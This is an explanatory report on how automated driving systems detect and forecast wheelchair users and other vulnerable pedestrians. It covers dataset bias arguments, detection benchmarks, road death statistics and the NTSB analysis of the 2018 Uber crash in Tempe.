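The delay grows slowly with the amount of data. Ten times as many ordinary wheelchairs add about one and a half frames, and even a million would delay the corrected prediction only to the ninth frame, or 12.5 metres. So this mechanism cannot keep the prediction wrong for long once there is clear evidence of movement. It is most dangerous when the car has little time or little evidence. In the extreme case, a still image, both models predict that she will move away from the road, and the one with more data is more confident, which is the result Treviranus reports.

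The calculation also assumes that each frame is independent evidence, but real frames are correlated. If a parked car hides part of the wheelchair, the same measurement error may last for a second or more, and a model should give the repeated evidence less weight. If every frame after the first carries only a third of the weight, it divides the odds by the cube root of five, about 1.71. The first model then needs three frames and the second needs eleven, by which time the car has gone 15.3 metres. With moderate braking, it would then hit her at about 31 km/h, though an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared would still save her. If the frames are perfectly correlated, those after the first add no evidence and neither model ever changes its conclusion. A model that treats correlated frames as independent will change its conclusion quickly, even when the supposed movement is only a measurement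 error.

Boxes in the training data can also be correlated. At ten labels a second, 998 boxes could come from one wheelchair user in view for 100 seconds. If they came from ten people, the justified odds would be closer to 11 to 1, but a training program that counts every box as a separate example would still give 999 to 1. Oversampling also inflates the odds without adding any new people. Showing the model each of the 998 examples ten times would raise the odds to 9,981 to 1, and the model would not change its prediction until the sixth frame.

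### Treviranus's argument about outliers

Treviranus sees the test as one instance of a much wider problem. Since 1979 she has asked people she meets what they need to thrive. She told This is HCD that the answers look like a starburst when she plots them, with about 80% of the needs packed into the middle fifth of the space and the rest scattered around it. Disabled people tend to be at the edge, far from one another. In her view, statistical conclusions are accurate for people in the middle, less accurate further out, and wrong at the edge.

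People at the edge can also be removed from the data before training begins. In the 2017 article, Treviranus points out that researchers "clean" data by removing points that look like errors, and that a person who moves in an unusual way looks like an error. A tracker could easily do this to Adam, since a wheelchair that faces one way and moves the other looks like a faulty orientation estimate. Annotators who see a wheelchair moving left may also draw its box facing left, which turns the one example of backward travel into another example of forward travel. In *Disability, Bias, and AI*, Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) quote the disability scholar Karen Nakamura, who similarly suspects that the people training these systems may themselves misrecognise wheelchair users.

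Her most ambitious claim is that complete data would not solve the problem. In her keynote at W3C's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Accessibility Research Symposium 2023*, she argued that even if developers filled every gap, each unusual pattern would still be a minority and carry little weight in the algorithm. Whittaker and colleagues similarly argue that the definition of disability covers so many changing conditions that adding categories to a dataset cannot ensure that disabled people are represented.

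Standard checks for bias may miss the problem too. Trewin and colleagues explain that these checks usually compare a protected group with everyone else and need enough people in each group for a meaningful comparison. A car could easily pass a check on wheelchair users as a group even if it fails the one member who travels backwards.

This is a strong argument about averages, but neural networks can also learn that a pattern holds only under certain conditions. Suppose a training set has a thousand wheelchair users, twelve of whom are looking over their shoulder with their feet pushing against the ground. If ten of those twelve moved backwards, Laplace's rule applied to that posture gives odds of 11 to 3 in favour of backward movement, however many other wheelchair users moved forwards. A network that had learned this pattern could predict Adam's direction before he moved. It is uncertain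 whether a network would learn it from so few examples, but the fact that they are a minority does not rule it out.

The keynote's main example was hiring software, which fits Treviranus's argument better than driving does. An applicant whom the software rejects may never get a chance to correct the mistake, but a car receives new evidence about a wheelchair user several times a second. A forecasting model that uses only past positions also ignores which way a person is facing, so it would treat someone rolling backwards into the road much like anyone else entering it at that speed. Treviranus told This is HCD that systems still have not solved the problem she found, but she did not cite a newer test.

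Treviranus has also proposed a remedy, the "lawnmower of justice", which she calls a very early model. It cuts the top off the bell curve so that common cases no longer dominate the learning. In the wheelchair example, keeping only ten of the 998 ordinary wheelchairs would bring the odds back to 11 to 1 and the delay back to two frames. But it would also discard 988 examples that could have helped the car recognise wheelchairs. A developer could avoid this loss by training the detector on all the examples and using only the smaller set to train the forecasting model to predict direction.

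### When more data helps

In the example, adding ten recordings of backward-moving wheelchairs to the 998 ordinary ones lowers the odds that a wheelchair moves the way its user faces from 999:1 to about 91:1. The model then needs three frames instead of five, so the ten unusual recordings undo most of the harm that 988 ordinary ones caused.

Ordinary recordings can also help if they improve how the car measures movement. Suppose that training on all 998 wheelchairs makes the tracker so precise that each frame provides evidence of 40 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The second model then reverses its conclusion after two frames, as quickly as the first. Adding data usually changes both the model's expectation and the quality of its evidence, so nobody can tell from the size of a dataset whether it will make the car slower or faster to notice Adam.

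The result also depends on the car's decision rule. So far the car has yielded only when backward movement was more likely than not, which is reckless near a person beside a road. If it yields at a 10% chance, the first model needs one frame and the second needs three. The car could also weigh how bad each mistake would be. At odds of 999 to 1 against backward movement, and with no sign of movement yet, it should yield if hitting the woman is more than 999 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, and most people would put the ratio far higher. On this view, the model's estimate from the 998 wheelchairs, that one user in a thousand will move backward, may be quite accurate, and the car's mistake is to treat that chance as zero.

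Engineers reasonably object that a car would hardly move in a city if it stopped whenever there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of somebody entering the road, and that sudden stops can cause collisions from behind. But a car can also yield by slowing down a little. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 8.7 metres to stop from 30 km/h, compared with 24.1 metres from 50 km/h, so slowing down leaves plenty of room to wait for a few more frames.

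### Fixing one case and worsening another

A developer who hears about Adam might oversample backward-moving wheelchairs until they are as common in the training data as forward-moving ones. The model then gives both directions equal probability. This helps Adam, but it makes the model slower to predict the movements of wheelchair users who travel forward.

Suppose a car brakes once it estimates at least a 60% probability that a wheelchair user is about to enter its path. Before the retraining, it needs five frames to reach that threshold for a person who backs into the road, and none for a person who faces the road and rolls forwards, because its initial estimate is already high enough. After the retraining, it needs one frame for each. It therefore brakes four frames, or 5.6 metres, earlier for the person moving backwards and one frame, or 1.4 metres, later for the person moving forwards.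 If one wheelchair user in 500 moves backwards, the others lose a total of 499 frames for every four gained.

The retraining may still be right. Depending on how much room the car has, a short delay for many people could be harmless while a long delay for one is fatal. A developer who looks only at the average delay will reject the change, but looking only at Adam's case would miss the added delay for other people. Trewin and colleagues therefore recommend repeating explicit tests after each update, to check that a system which "gets better for people overall" does not get worse for some of them.

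Schwirten and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous labels is a small real example of such a trade, since their detector raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people. A neural network uses the same adjustable values for many kinds of object, so a change can also affect cases that seem unrelated to it. Further training on wheelchairs can alter how the network handles prams or cyclists. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it wipes out much of an earlier skill. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the risk, but developers discover side effects only in the cases they retest.

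### What a replication would need

Repeating the test would be fairly simple today. A researcher could take one forecasting system and train several versions that differ only in their wheelchair data: none, a few ordinary wheelchairs, many ordinary wheelchairs, and many ordinary wheelchairs plus some that move backwards. Because training involves chance, the researcher would train each version several times. The researcher would then run every version on the same recordings and save the output of each step, including the box, the label, the direction the person seems to face, the forecast and the decision. These records would show whether the system had failed to detect the person or had mispredicted her direction.

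If Treviranus's explanation is right, the network's confidence in the wrong direction should rise with the number of ordinary wheelchairs in the training data and fall when the data includes wheelchairs moving backward. The effect should be strongest for still images and the first few frames of a video, and much weaker for people walking backward. If confidence rises just as much for people walking backward, the more likely cause is that the network became more confident about everything.

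A few successful trials are weak evidence that a system is reliable. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 independent trials without a mistake. 300 frames of Adam on one afternoon would not count as 300 trials, because the frames would not be independent.

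Finding the recordings would be the hardest part, because public driving datasets contain so few wheelchair users of any kind. A simple substitute is to reverse fixed-camera video of people wheeling themselves forward. The direction would be right, but the arms, feet and head would not move as they do when someone really travels backward, so a network that relies on posture might fail because of the unnatural movements rather than the direction of travel. Moura warns against letting artificial data replace recordings of disabled people.

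Real recordings put the privacy of the people in them at risk. Trewin and colleagues point out that removing names does little to protect someone who is the only wheelchair user in the neighbourhood, and a person who crosses the road backwards is even easier to identify. A researcher could let participants decide who may use the recordings and for how long, and could publish the models' outputs without the video. Those outputs would still show how confident the models were before and after the added data, and what they were confident about, which the original story left out.

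## Experiments on detecting people who use wheelchairs

Treviranus's account of her friend is mainly about predicting where someone will go. Most published experiments test the earlier step of detecting a wheelchair user and labeling them correctly. Their results seem to conflict. In a 2021 simulation, wheelchair users were the hardest people to detect, but in two later datasets they were among the easiest.

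### Road deaths among wheelchair users

Automated cars would replace human drivers, who have a poor record with wheelchair users. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, estimated how many wheelchair users died as pedestrians in US road crashes from 2006 to 2012. The federal record of fatal crashes, which relies on police reports, included 185 such deaths, and a search of newspapers found 107. Only 37 deaths appeared in both, so neither source was complete.

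Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, estimates a total from this kind of overlap. The federal record identified 37 of the newspapers' 107 deaths, or about 35%. If it identified the same share of all such deaths, the total was 185 × 107 / 37, or 535. Kraemer and Benton used a version of the formula that corrects for small samples:

N = (185 + 1) × (107 + 1) / (37 + 1) − 1 ≈ 528

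The 95% confidence interval runs from 409 to 647. The formula assumes that the two sources are independent. If newspapers tended to report the same deaths that police recorded carefully, the overlap is too large and the true total is higher than the estimate. Of the 70 deaths that only the newspapers identified as involving a wheelchair, 67 were in the federal record, but as pedestrian deaths with no mention of a wheelchair.

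Wheelchair users account for an estimated 75 or so of the nearly 5,000 annual pedestrian deaths given in BMJ's *US pedestrian wheelchair users third more likely to die in car crashes* (2015). Their annual death rate was 2.07 per 100,000, compared with 1.52 in the general population. That is 36% higher, although the interval runs from about 5% to 67%. The excess was among men, whose rate was 3.95 for wheelchair users and 2.15 for the general population. Women who used wheelchairs had a slightly lower rate than other women, which could be due to chance.

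The 36% figure compares risk per person per year, regardless of how much time people spend near roads. If wheelchair users spend less time in traffic than other people, their risk on each trip is more than 36% higher. Later writers sometimes misread the figure. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) describes it as a higher mortality rate "in car-related accidents", as if it were the risk of dying once hit by a car.

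In 146 of the 191 crashes with usable information (76%), Kraemer and Benton found no sign that the driver had tried to avoid the collision. Thirty-one drivers braked, seven steered and six did both. Darkness is only part of the explanation, since nearly half of the deaths happened in full daylight. Police listed poor visibility of the wheelchair user as a factor in 15% of cases.

These figures do not show that drivers overlook wheelchair users more than other pedestrians, because Kraemer and Benton did not make that comparison. Fatal crashes also over-represent drivers who did nothing to avoid the crash, since those who brake in time rarely kill anyone. But an automated car that detects the person could prevent some of these deaths just by braking.

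### Simulated wheelchair users

*X World* uses simulation because recordings of wheelchair users are scarce, expensive to collect and a risk to the privacy of the people in them. The paper opens with an incident involving Starship Technologies, which paused its delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh in October 2019, within days of launching them. A robot waiting to cross a road had reportedly blocked the kerb ramp and left a doctoral student in a wheelchair stuck in the road among moving traffic.

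The developers worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its 28 pedestrian figures, 22 adults and six children, could do little more than walk. The developers designed 28 wheelchairs and canes that any figure can use, then adjusted each figure's pose, gait and choice of route to suit. A figure with a cane might tap it or sweep it from side to side. Four virtual cameras surrounded a car, and two more recorded the view from the pavement. The developers kept 72,000 images from forty simulated hours in five towns, with varied weather and light. These images contain 224,951 pedestrians, including 18,803 who use wheelchairs. Software used the simulator's own data to identify the object shown in each pixel, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

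For comparison, the developers labelled 383 real images from 80 online videos, showing 264 wheelchair users. They used both collections for instance segmentation, in which a network marks the exact pixels of each person or object. They started with two versions of a standard network, Mask R-CNN, one trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the other on the street scenes in Cityscapes. They tested each version before and after further training on the simulated images.

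The score is average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software sorts the network's detections from most to least confident and, at each correct one, calculates the share of detections so far that are correct. Average precision is roughly the mean of those shares, with a zero for every person the network misses. For example, if there are two wheelchair users and the sorted list runs correct, wrong, correct, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is about 83. The usual form of the score also averages over increasingly strict standards for how closely the detected outline must match the true one.

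In the first experiment, the network only had to separate people from vehicles. The developers then scored each type of person separately, on simulated images:

| Training | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| COCO, then simulation | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Cityscapes | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| Cityscapes, then simulation | 63.0 | 31.5 | 48.0 |

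The score of 1.2 is alarming because Cityscapes consists of street scenes, the closest match to what a car's cameras record. The network could also lose points by finding wheelchair users but outlining them poorly, so the score does not mean that it missed 99% of them. Training on the simulated images helped every group. With COCO, the score for wheelchair users rose from less than a third of the score for other pedestrians to half of it, but the gap grew from 21 to 32 points.

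A second experiment had eight classes, including wheelchair users, wheelchairs and canes. In unfamiliar simulated towns, the COCO version scored 38.0 for wheelchair users. Adding unfamiliar weather hardly changed the score (37.3), but adding unfamiliar wheelchair and cane designs instead reduced it to 26.0. The network had apparently learned the particular chairs in its training data better than the features wheelchairs share. It also tended to confuse wheelchairs with bicycles and other two-wheeled vehicles. Canes scored below 1 in every test, despite the thousands of examples.

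Simulation alone was of little use on real images. These are the COCO results:

| Further training | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.5 |
| Simulated images | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Real images | 39.0 | 28.2 |
| Both | 38.5 | 30.3 |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the rest, because the original network could label everyone a person while the others had to choose the right type. The network did far worse after training on 72,000 simulated images than after training on at most a few hundred real ones. Its score for other pedestrians also collapsed, which looks like the catastrophic forgetting that can follow narrow retraining. Combining simulated and real images raised the score for wheelchair users by 2.1 points, or 0.6 in the Cityscapes version. Gains of that size could easily be due to chance, because the test included so few real wheelchair users.

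### Why later tests gave higher scores

*Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2024) introduced the Bowling Green Vulnerable Pedestrian dataset. It has 2,000 images, mostly from the internet, and 5,932 bounding boxes in four classes: children without a disability, elderly people without a disability, people with a disability, and everyone else, labelled "Non-Vulnerable". The disability class covers users of wheelchairs, walkers, mobility scooters, crutches and canes. Sharma and colleagues took five detectors pretrained on COCO and fine-tuned them on 1,405 of the images.

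All five detectors did best on people with a disability. The strongest, YOLOX, scored 68.0 for them on the same kind of average precision, compared with 56.4 for children, 52.4 for elderly people and 47.8 for the "Non-Vulnerable". Sharma and colleagues suggest that the regular shapes of wheelchairs and canes make this class easier to recognise. All the detectors performed poorly against dark backgrounds, often missing pedestrians completely.

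Tests of seven detectors on *PMMA*, the dataset that labels occupied and empty wheelchairs separately, gave similar results in 2026. YOLOX scored 72.2 for people moving their own wheelchairs and 44.1 for pedestrians without a mobility aid. Cane users were the hardest to detect, and no detector scored above 14.0 for them.

Much of this apparent advantage comes from the choice of classes, because a wheelchair is much harder to overlook than a cane or a person's age. In the Bowling Green test, the elderly class starts at an apparent age of 50, and one researcher judged who looked old enough. A detector that finds a woman of 60 but labels her "Non-Vulnerable" therefore loses points. In PMMA, a detector loses points if it finds a man with a cane but misses the cane. Both mistakes lower the scores of the groups that wheelchair users are compared with, but neither matters to a car that yields to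 everyone on foot.

The tests were also easier than a real street. PMMA shows graduate students, none of whom normally uses a mobility aid, filmed in one car park on a single day. The same three wheelchairs were used for training and testing. In the simulation, unfamiliar wheelchairs and canes lowered the score by almost a third, so PMMA's 72.2 probably overstates how well the detector would handle a wheelchair it had never seen. PMMA's camera stood on a four-metre pole, which gave it a clearer view than a car has from behind a parked van. The Bowling Green annotators skipped people who were too small in the image to identify, but a car needs to detect people while they are still far away. If the disability class is spread evenly, the Bowling Green test set has only about 90 examples of it.

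Differences in training explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. The low scores of 1.2 and 8.9 came from networks that had never learned wheelchair users as a class, while the high scores came from detectors trained on similar images of them. Detectors can learn to recognise wheelchairs well under favourable conditions. The Bowling Green and PMMA researchers reported scores only after such training, so their results do not show how well an ordinary detector does without it.

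PMMA also tested tracking. In one test video with 35 true tracks, the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451, including any from false detections. Each time the software treats a person as someone new, it loses their history and has to work out their speed and direction again. In the previous section's example, the car needed several frames of backward movement to correct its forecast, and it would have to start collecting those frames again if the track broke.

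### Telling one wheelchair from another

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) presents 467 photographs for testing whether software can tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones. The classification is intended to help with boarding. For example, an automated taxi that recognises a heavy powered chair could prepare the right ramp instructions and restraints before its passenger reaches the door. The benchmark does not test whether a moving car would detect a wheelchair user crossing the road.

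Ahmed and colleagues trained four models on 4,362 other images and tested them on 194 of the photographs. The best, ConvNeXt-Tiny, was right 92.1% of the time. It recognised 94.8% of manual chairs but only 83.7% of powered ones. Excluding the 30% of images with the lowest confidence raised its accuracy on the rest to 98.0%. A taxi could ask the passenger when confidence was low, but a car approaching someone in the road at speed could not.

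One of the four was SigLIP 2, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text. The researchers left it unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. It scored 75.6%. Since 147 of the 194 photographs show manual chairs, a program that always answered "manual" would score 75.8%. SigLIP 2 still did more than guess, recognising 61% of the powered chairs, but its broad training had not taught it the difference between manual and powered chairs in a form that a simple classifier could use well. A vision-language model might do better if the researchers retrained all of it.

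Ahmed and colleagues discarded 75 test images from PMMA because their annotators had judged the chairs to be powered, whereas PMMA describes its wheelchair class as "self-propelled". In PMMA, the term seems to mean only that nobody is pushing the chair, but in California's traffic law it refers to a motor.

### The King's College fairness study

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues at King's College London, Peking University and other institutions tested how well detectors with no special training detect different groups of people on real streets. They ran eight published detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. They added 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, used 3,513 skin tone labels, and calculated each detector's miss rate for each group.

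On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Miss rates varied widely between detectors. Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults, while PRNet, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 61.3% of children and 44.7% of adults. The detectors missed men and women at nearly the same rate by day, but at night their miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for women.

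In August 2023, the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues reported that detectors were 7.52 points less accurate for people with darker skin. Later versions replaced that figure with an average gap of 0.44 points, with detectors missing lighter-skinned people slightly more often, although one of these versions still listed skin tone among the significant biases. The age gap barely changed, from 19.67 points to 20.14.

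Li and colleagues think that detectors miss children partly because children take up less of the image. The same could be true of wheelchair users, who are about as tall as a child when seated, although the chair makes them wider. Li and colleagues cannot test this because their study has no labels for disability. They say that disability is hard to judge consistently from a car's camera, and they encourage others to build datasets that include it. This difficulty is a good reason not to guess who has a disability, but a weaker reason not to label wheelchairs, because it is often easier to see a wheelchair than to tell whether someone 50 pixels tall is a child.

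Such a test might not need many people. If p₀ is the miss rate for other adults, which thousands of examples have already established, and p₁ is the rate for wheelchair users, then the number of wheelchair users needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference is about

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

About 40 wheelchair users would be enough to find a gap as large as the one for children (23.8% compared with 43.9%). Finding a gap of five percentage points would take about 590. These would have to be different people, not repeated images of the same person.

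### The dispute over collecting disability data

Li and colleagues want more disability data so that others can measure bias, and Sharma and colleagues want it for training, because they attribute bias more to the data than to the design of the detectors. The AI Now Institute's 2019 report, by Whittaker and colleagues, gives two reasons for caution. The first is that a more inclusive dataset holds more information about disabled people, who may have good reason to keep it private because disclosure can lead to stigma and discrimination. The second is the objection, mentioned in the previous section, that disability is too varied and changeable for a fixed list of categories.

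The Bowling Green dataset shows how labels can misdescribe people. Its annotators judged disability by eye, so a young man with a serious heart condition would be labelled "Non-Vulnerable". A woman in a fast powered wheelchair and a man walking slowly with a cane would be in the same class, even though a car should expect them to move differently. A six-year-old in a wheelchair would also be in that class and would not be counted as a child.

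PMMA avoids some of this because its labels describe equipment. Its "wheelchair" class contains only students who can walk, but the label is still correct. A car has to detect that someone is sitting in a wheelchair, but doesn't need to determine why. The objection to fixed categories is therefore much stronger against a class for disabled people than against one for wheelchairs. It still partly applies to a wheelchair class, because an equipment label doesn't show much about how a particular person moves, as the example of Treviranus's friend illustrates.

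Privacy is the harder problem. Researchers have tried several ways to protect the people in their images, and each has a cost:

| Method | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate people | *X World* | Poor results on real images without real training data |
| Film volunteers who do not use wheelchairs | *PMMA* | Movements may differ from those of regular users |
| Record heat instead of visible light | Ni and colleagues | No colour, little texture and low resolution |
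| Blur faces | Ahmed and colleagues | The chair, body and location may still identify someone |

Ni and colleagues put eight heat-sensing cameras on poles at a junction and labelled 11,196 images from all four seasons. To give the people being recorded something in return, they designed a traffic light that stays green for up to six extra seconds when the system detects someone in a wheelchair or with another walking impairment. Faces are hard to make out in the images, but a neighbour could still recognise the only wheelchair user who regularly crosses there.

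The Bowling Green researchers and the developers of the simulation both used images that were already online, but a person who appears in a public video has not necessarily agreed to its use as training data. Ahmed and colleagues were more selective and rejected 116 candidate images because they showed children.

The risk to privacy also depends on what the data are for. Training a detector to recognise many kinds of wheelchair in all weathers may take thousands of images of real people, and developers often want to share them. About 40 wheelchair users are enough to test for a gap as large as the one for children. An independent tester could recruit and pay them, keep the recordings private, and run each company's detector on them without giving the company any images.

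## People pushing bicycles and carts: the Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Hers was the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by an automated car. Investigators obtained the car's record of each label and each predicted path, so the crash shows what a car does after it gets a label wrong. Tests on recorded images don't show this, because they measure how often software finds and labels people.

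The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes but does not decide legal liability. Its final report on the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, focuses on the software.

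### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which used lidar, radar and cameras. An employee, known as the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at 71 km/h, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was walking from the central reservation, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb, at a place with no crosswalk. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the line of sight between her and the car.

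Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 107 metres ahead. Uber's software based every later label on lidar data. It could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
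| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the right-hand side of an object that it predicted would stay still. Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The software detected that a collision was imminent, but it held back the brakes for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

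### Why the predictions were wrong

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its category. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and started again with only the new category's goal. When it first predicted a moving path for Herzberg, it had classified her as a vehicle from lidar data for only 0.3 seconds, in which she had walked about half a metre. It predicted that she would travel along the left lane as a car would. The label then switched several times in about a second. Uber's system kept tracking Herzberg until the crash, but after each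 switch it no longer used the earlier positions that showed she was crossing.

Software that extended Herzberg's path in a straight line from the discarded positions could have predicted her entry into the car's lane while the car was still 74 metres away. When radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the central reservation. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 6 metres from the reservation, based on the road's measurements. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would cross the 4.1-metre left lane in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. The car's log places her partly in its lane at 1.5 seconds.

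A separate fault was that Uber's software assigned the goal of crossing the street only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. The NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But it also explains that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, and could predict a crossing from their speed as long as the label stayed the same. The lack of a crosswalk therefore explains the missing goal better than it explains the missing label.

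Choosing a single label also discards information about the alternatives. Suppose the software is 40% sure that an object is a vehicle, 30% sure that it is a bicycle and 30% sure that it is a pedestrian. Suppose also that the chance of the object entering the car's lane is 2% for a vehicle, 10% for a bicycle and 80% for a pedestrian. Then the overall chance is

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.278

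With these invented figures, a car that considers all three possibilities estimates a 28% chance that it needs to slow down, while one that keeps only the most likely label, "vehicle", estimates 2%. The first car could respond sensibly to a person without ever settling on the right category.

### Whether the bicycle confused the software

Whittaker and colleagues asked whether the system misclassified Herzberg because of the bicycle, and whether it would also misclassify people on scooters and in wheelchairs. The NTSB report doesn't settle the first question. Herzberg held the bicycle at her left side and the car came from her right, so her body was between the car and the bicycle, with the wheels extending on either side of her. That might explain the label "bicycle", but this label first appeared 2.6 seconds before impact, after three seconds of "vehicle" and "other". Distance and darkness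 could also have affected the classification. She was near the limit of the lidar's stated range when it first detected her, and she is visible in the forward camera's video only from about two seconds before impact. Simulating the crash without the bicycle could help distinguish between these explanations.

The software lost Herzberg's motion history because it kept changing her label. The same would have happened to anyone else it kept relabelling, including a wheelchair user labelled a bicycle in one reading and "other" in the next.

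### Stopping distance and the delayed brakes

The car had plenty of room to stop when it first detected Herzberg. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At constant braking, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The recorded speed was 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second, so the car needed

19.8² / (2 × 7) = 28 metres

The car had 107 metres in which to stop, nearly four times the 28 metres it would have needed if the brakes had reached their full allowed force at once. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that force and the car would have needed about 41 metres. It could still have continued at full speed for more than three seconds after first detecting her and stopped in time.

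By the time the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres remained. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking beyond either of its limits. The system then took no action for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". Meanwhile, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. If the danger remained, the car would brake, provided that braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. If it could not, the car would sound a warning and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

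Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, though the NTSB does not report whether needless braking caused any of these collisions. But the design relied on the operator in the situations where there was least time to react.

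Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact with the same limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h instead of 63. With the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. The 56 and 37 km/h figures are estimates from the recorded speeds. Police found in tests that the car could brake at an average of 9 metres per second squared on that road. Braking at that rate from the start would have stopped it in about 21 metres, roughly the distance that was left.

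### The causes the NTSB assigned

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. An account in her name was streaming a television show during the whole drive. The camera facing her showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

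The arrangement made her inattention predictable. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and people are poor at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber also had cameras that could have caught the operator using her phone, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The company knew that some operators broke the phone rule, because checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 of them, and it had dismissed nine.

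The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way of prioritising conflicting commands.

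Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, often by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. But in a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

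The board addressed misclassification in a separate finding rather than in its statement of probable cause. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The board reasoned that a system under development will make mistakes, so the company testing it must make sure that something else catches them. Uber had good reason to expect this mistake, although it had not given its software the goal of handling people who cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and operator training included dummies crossing that way.

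This reasoning suits a test car with someone behind the wheel. The software's errors are still just as important, because a correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left ample room to stop even with the operator looking at her phone. The company would have needed to supervise its operators even if the software had been correct, because the next failure could have been something else. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so much more depends on the software's ability to classify people and predict their movement.

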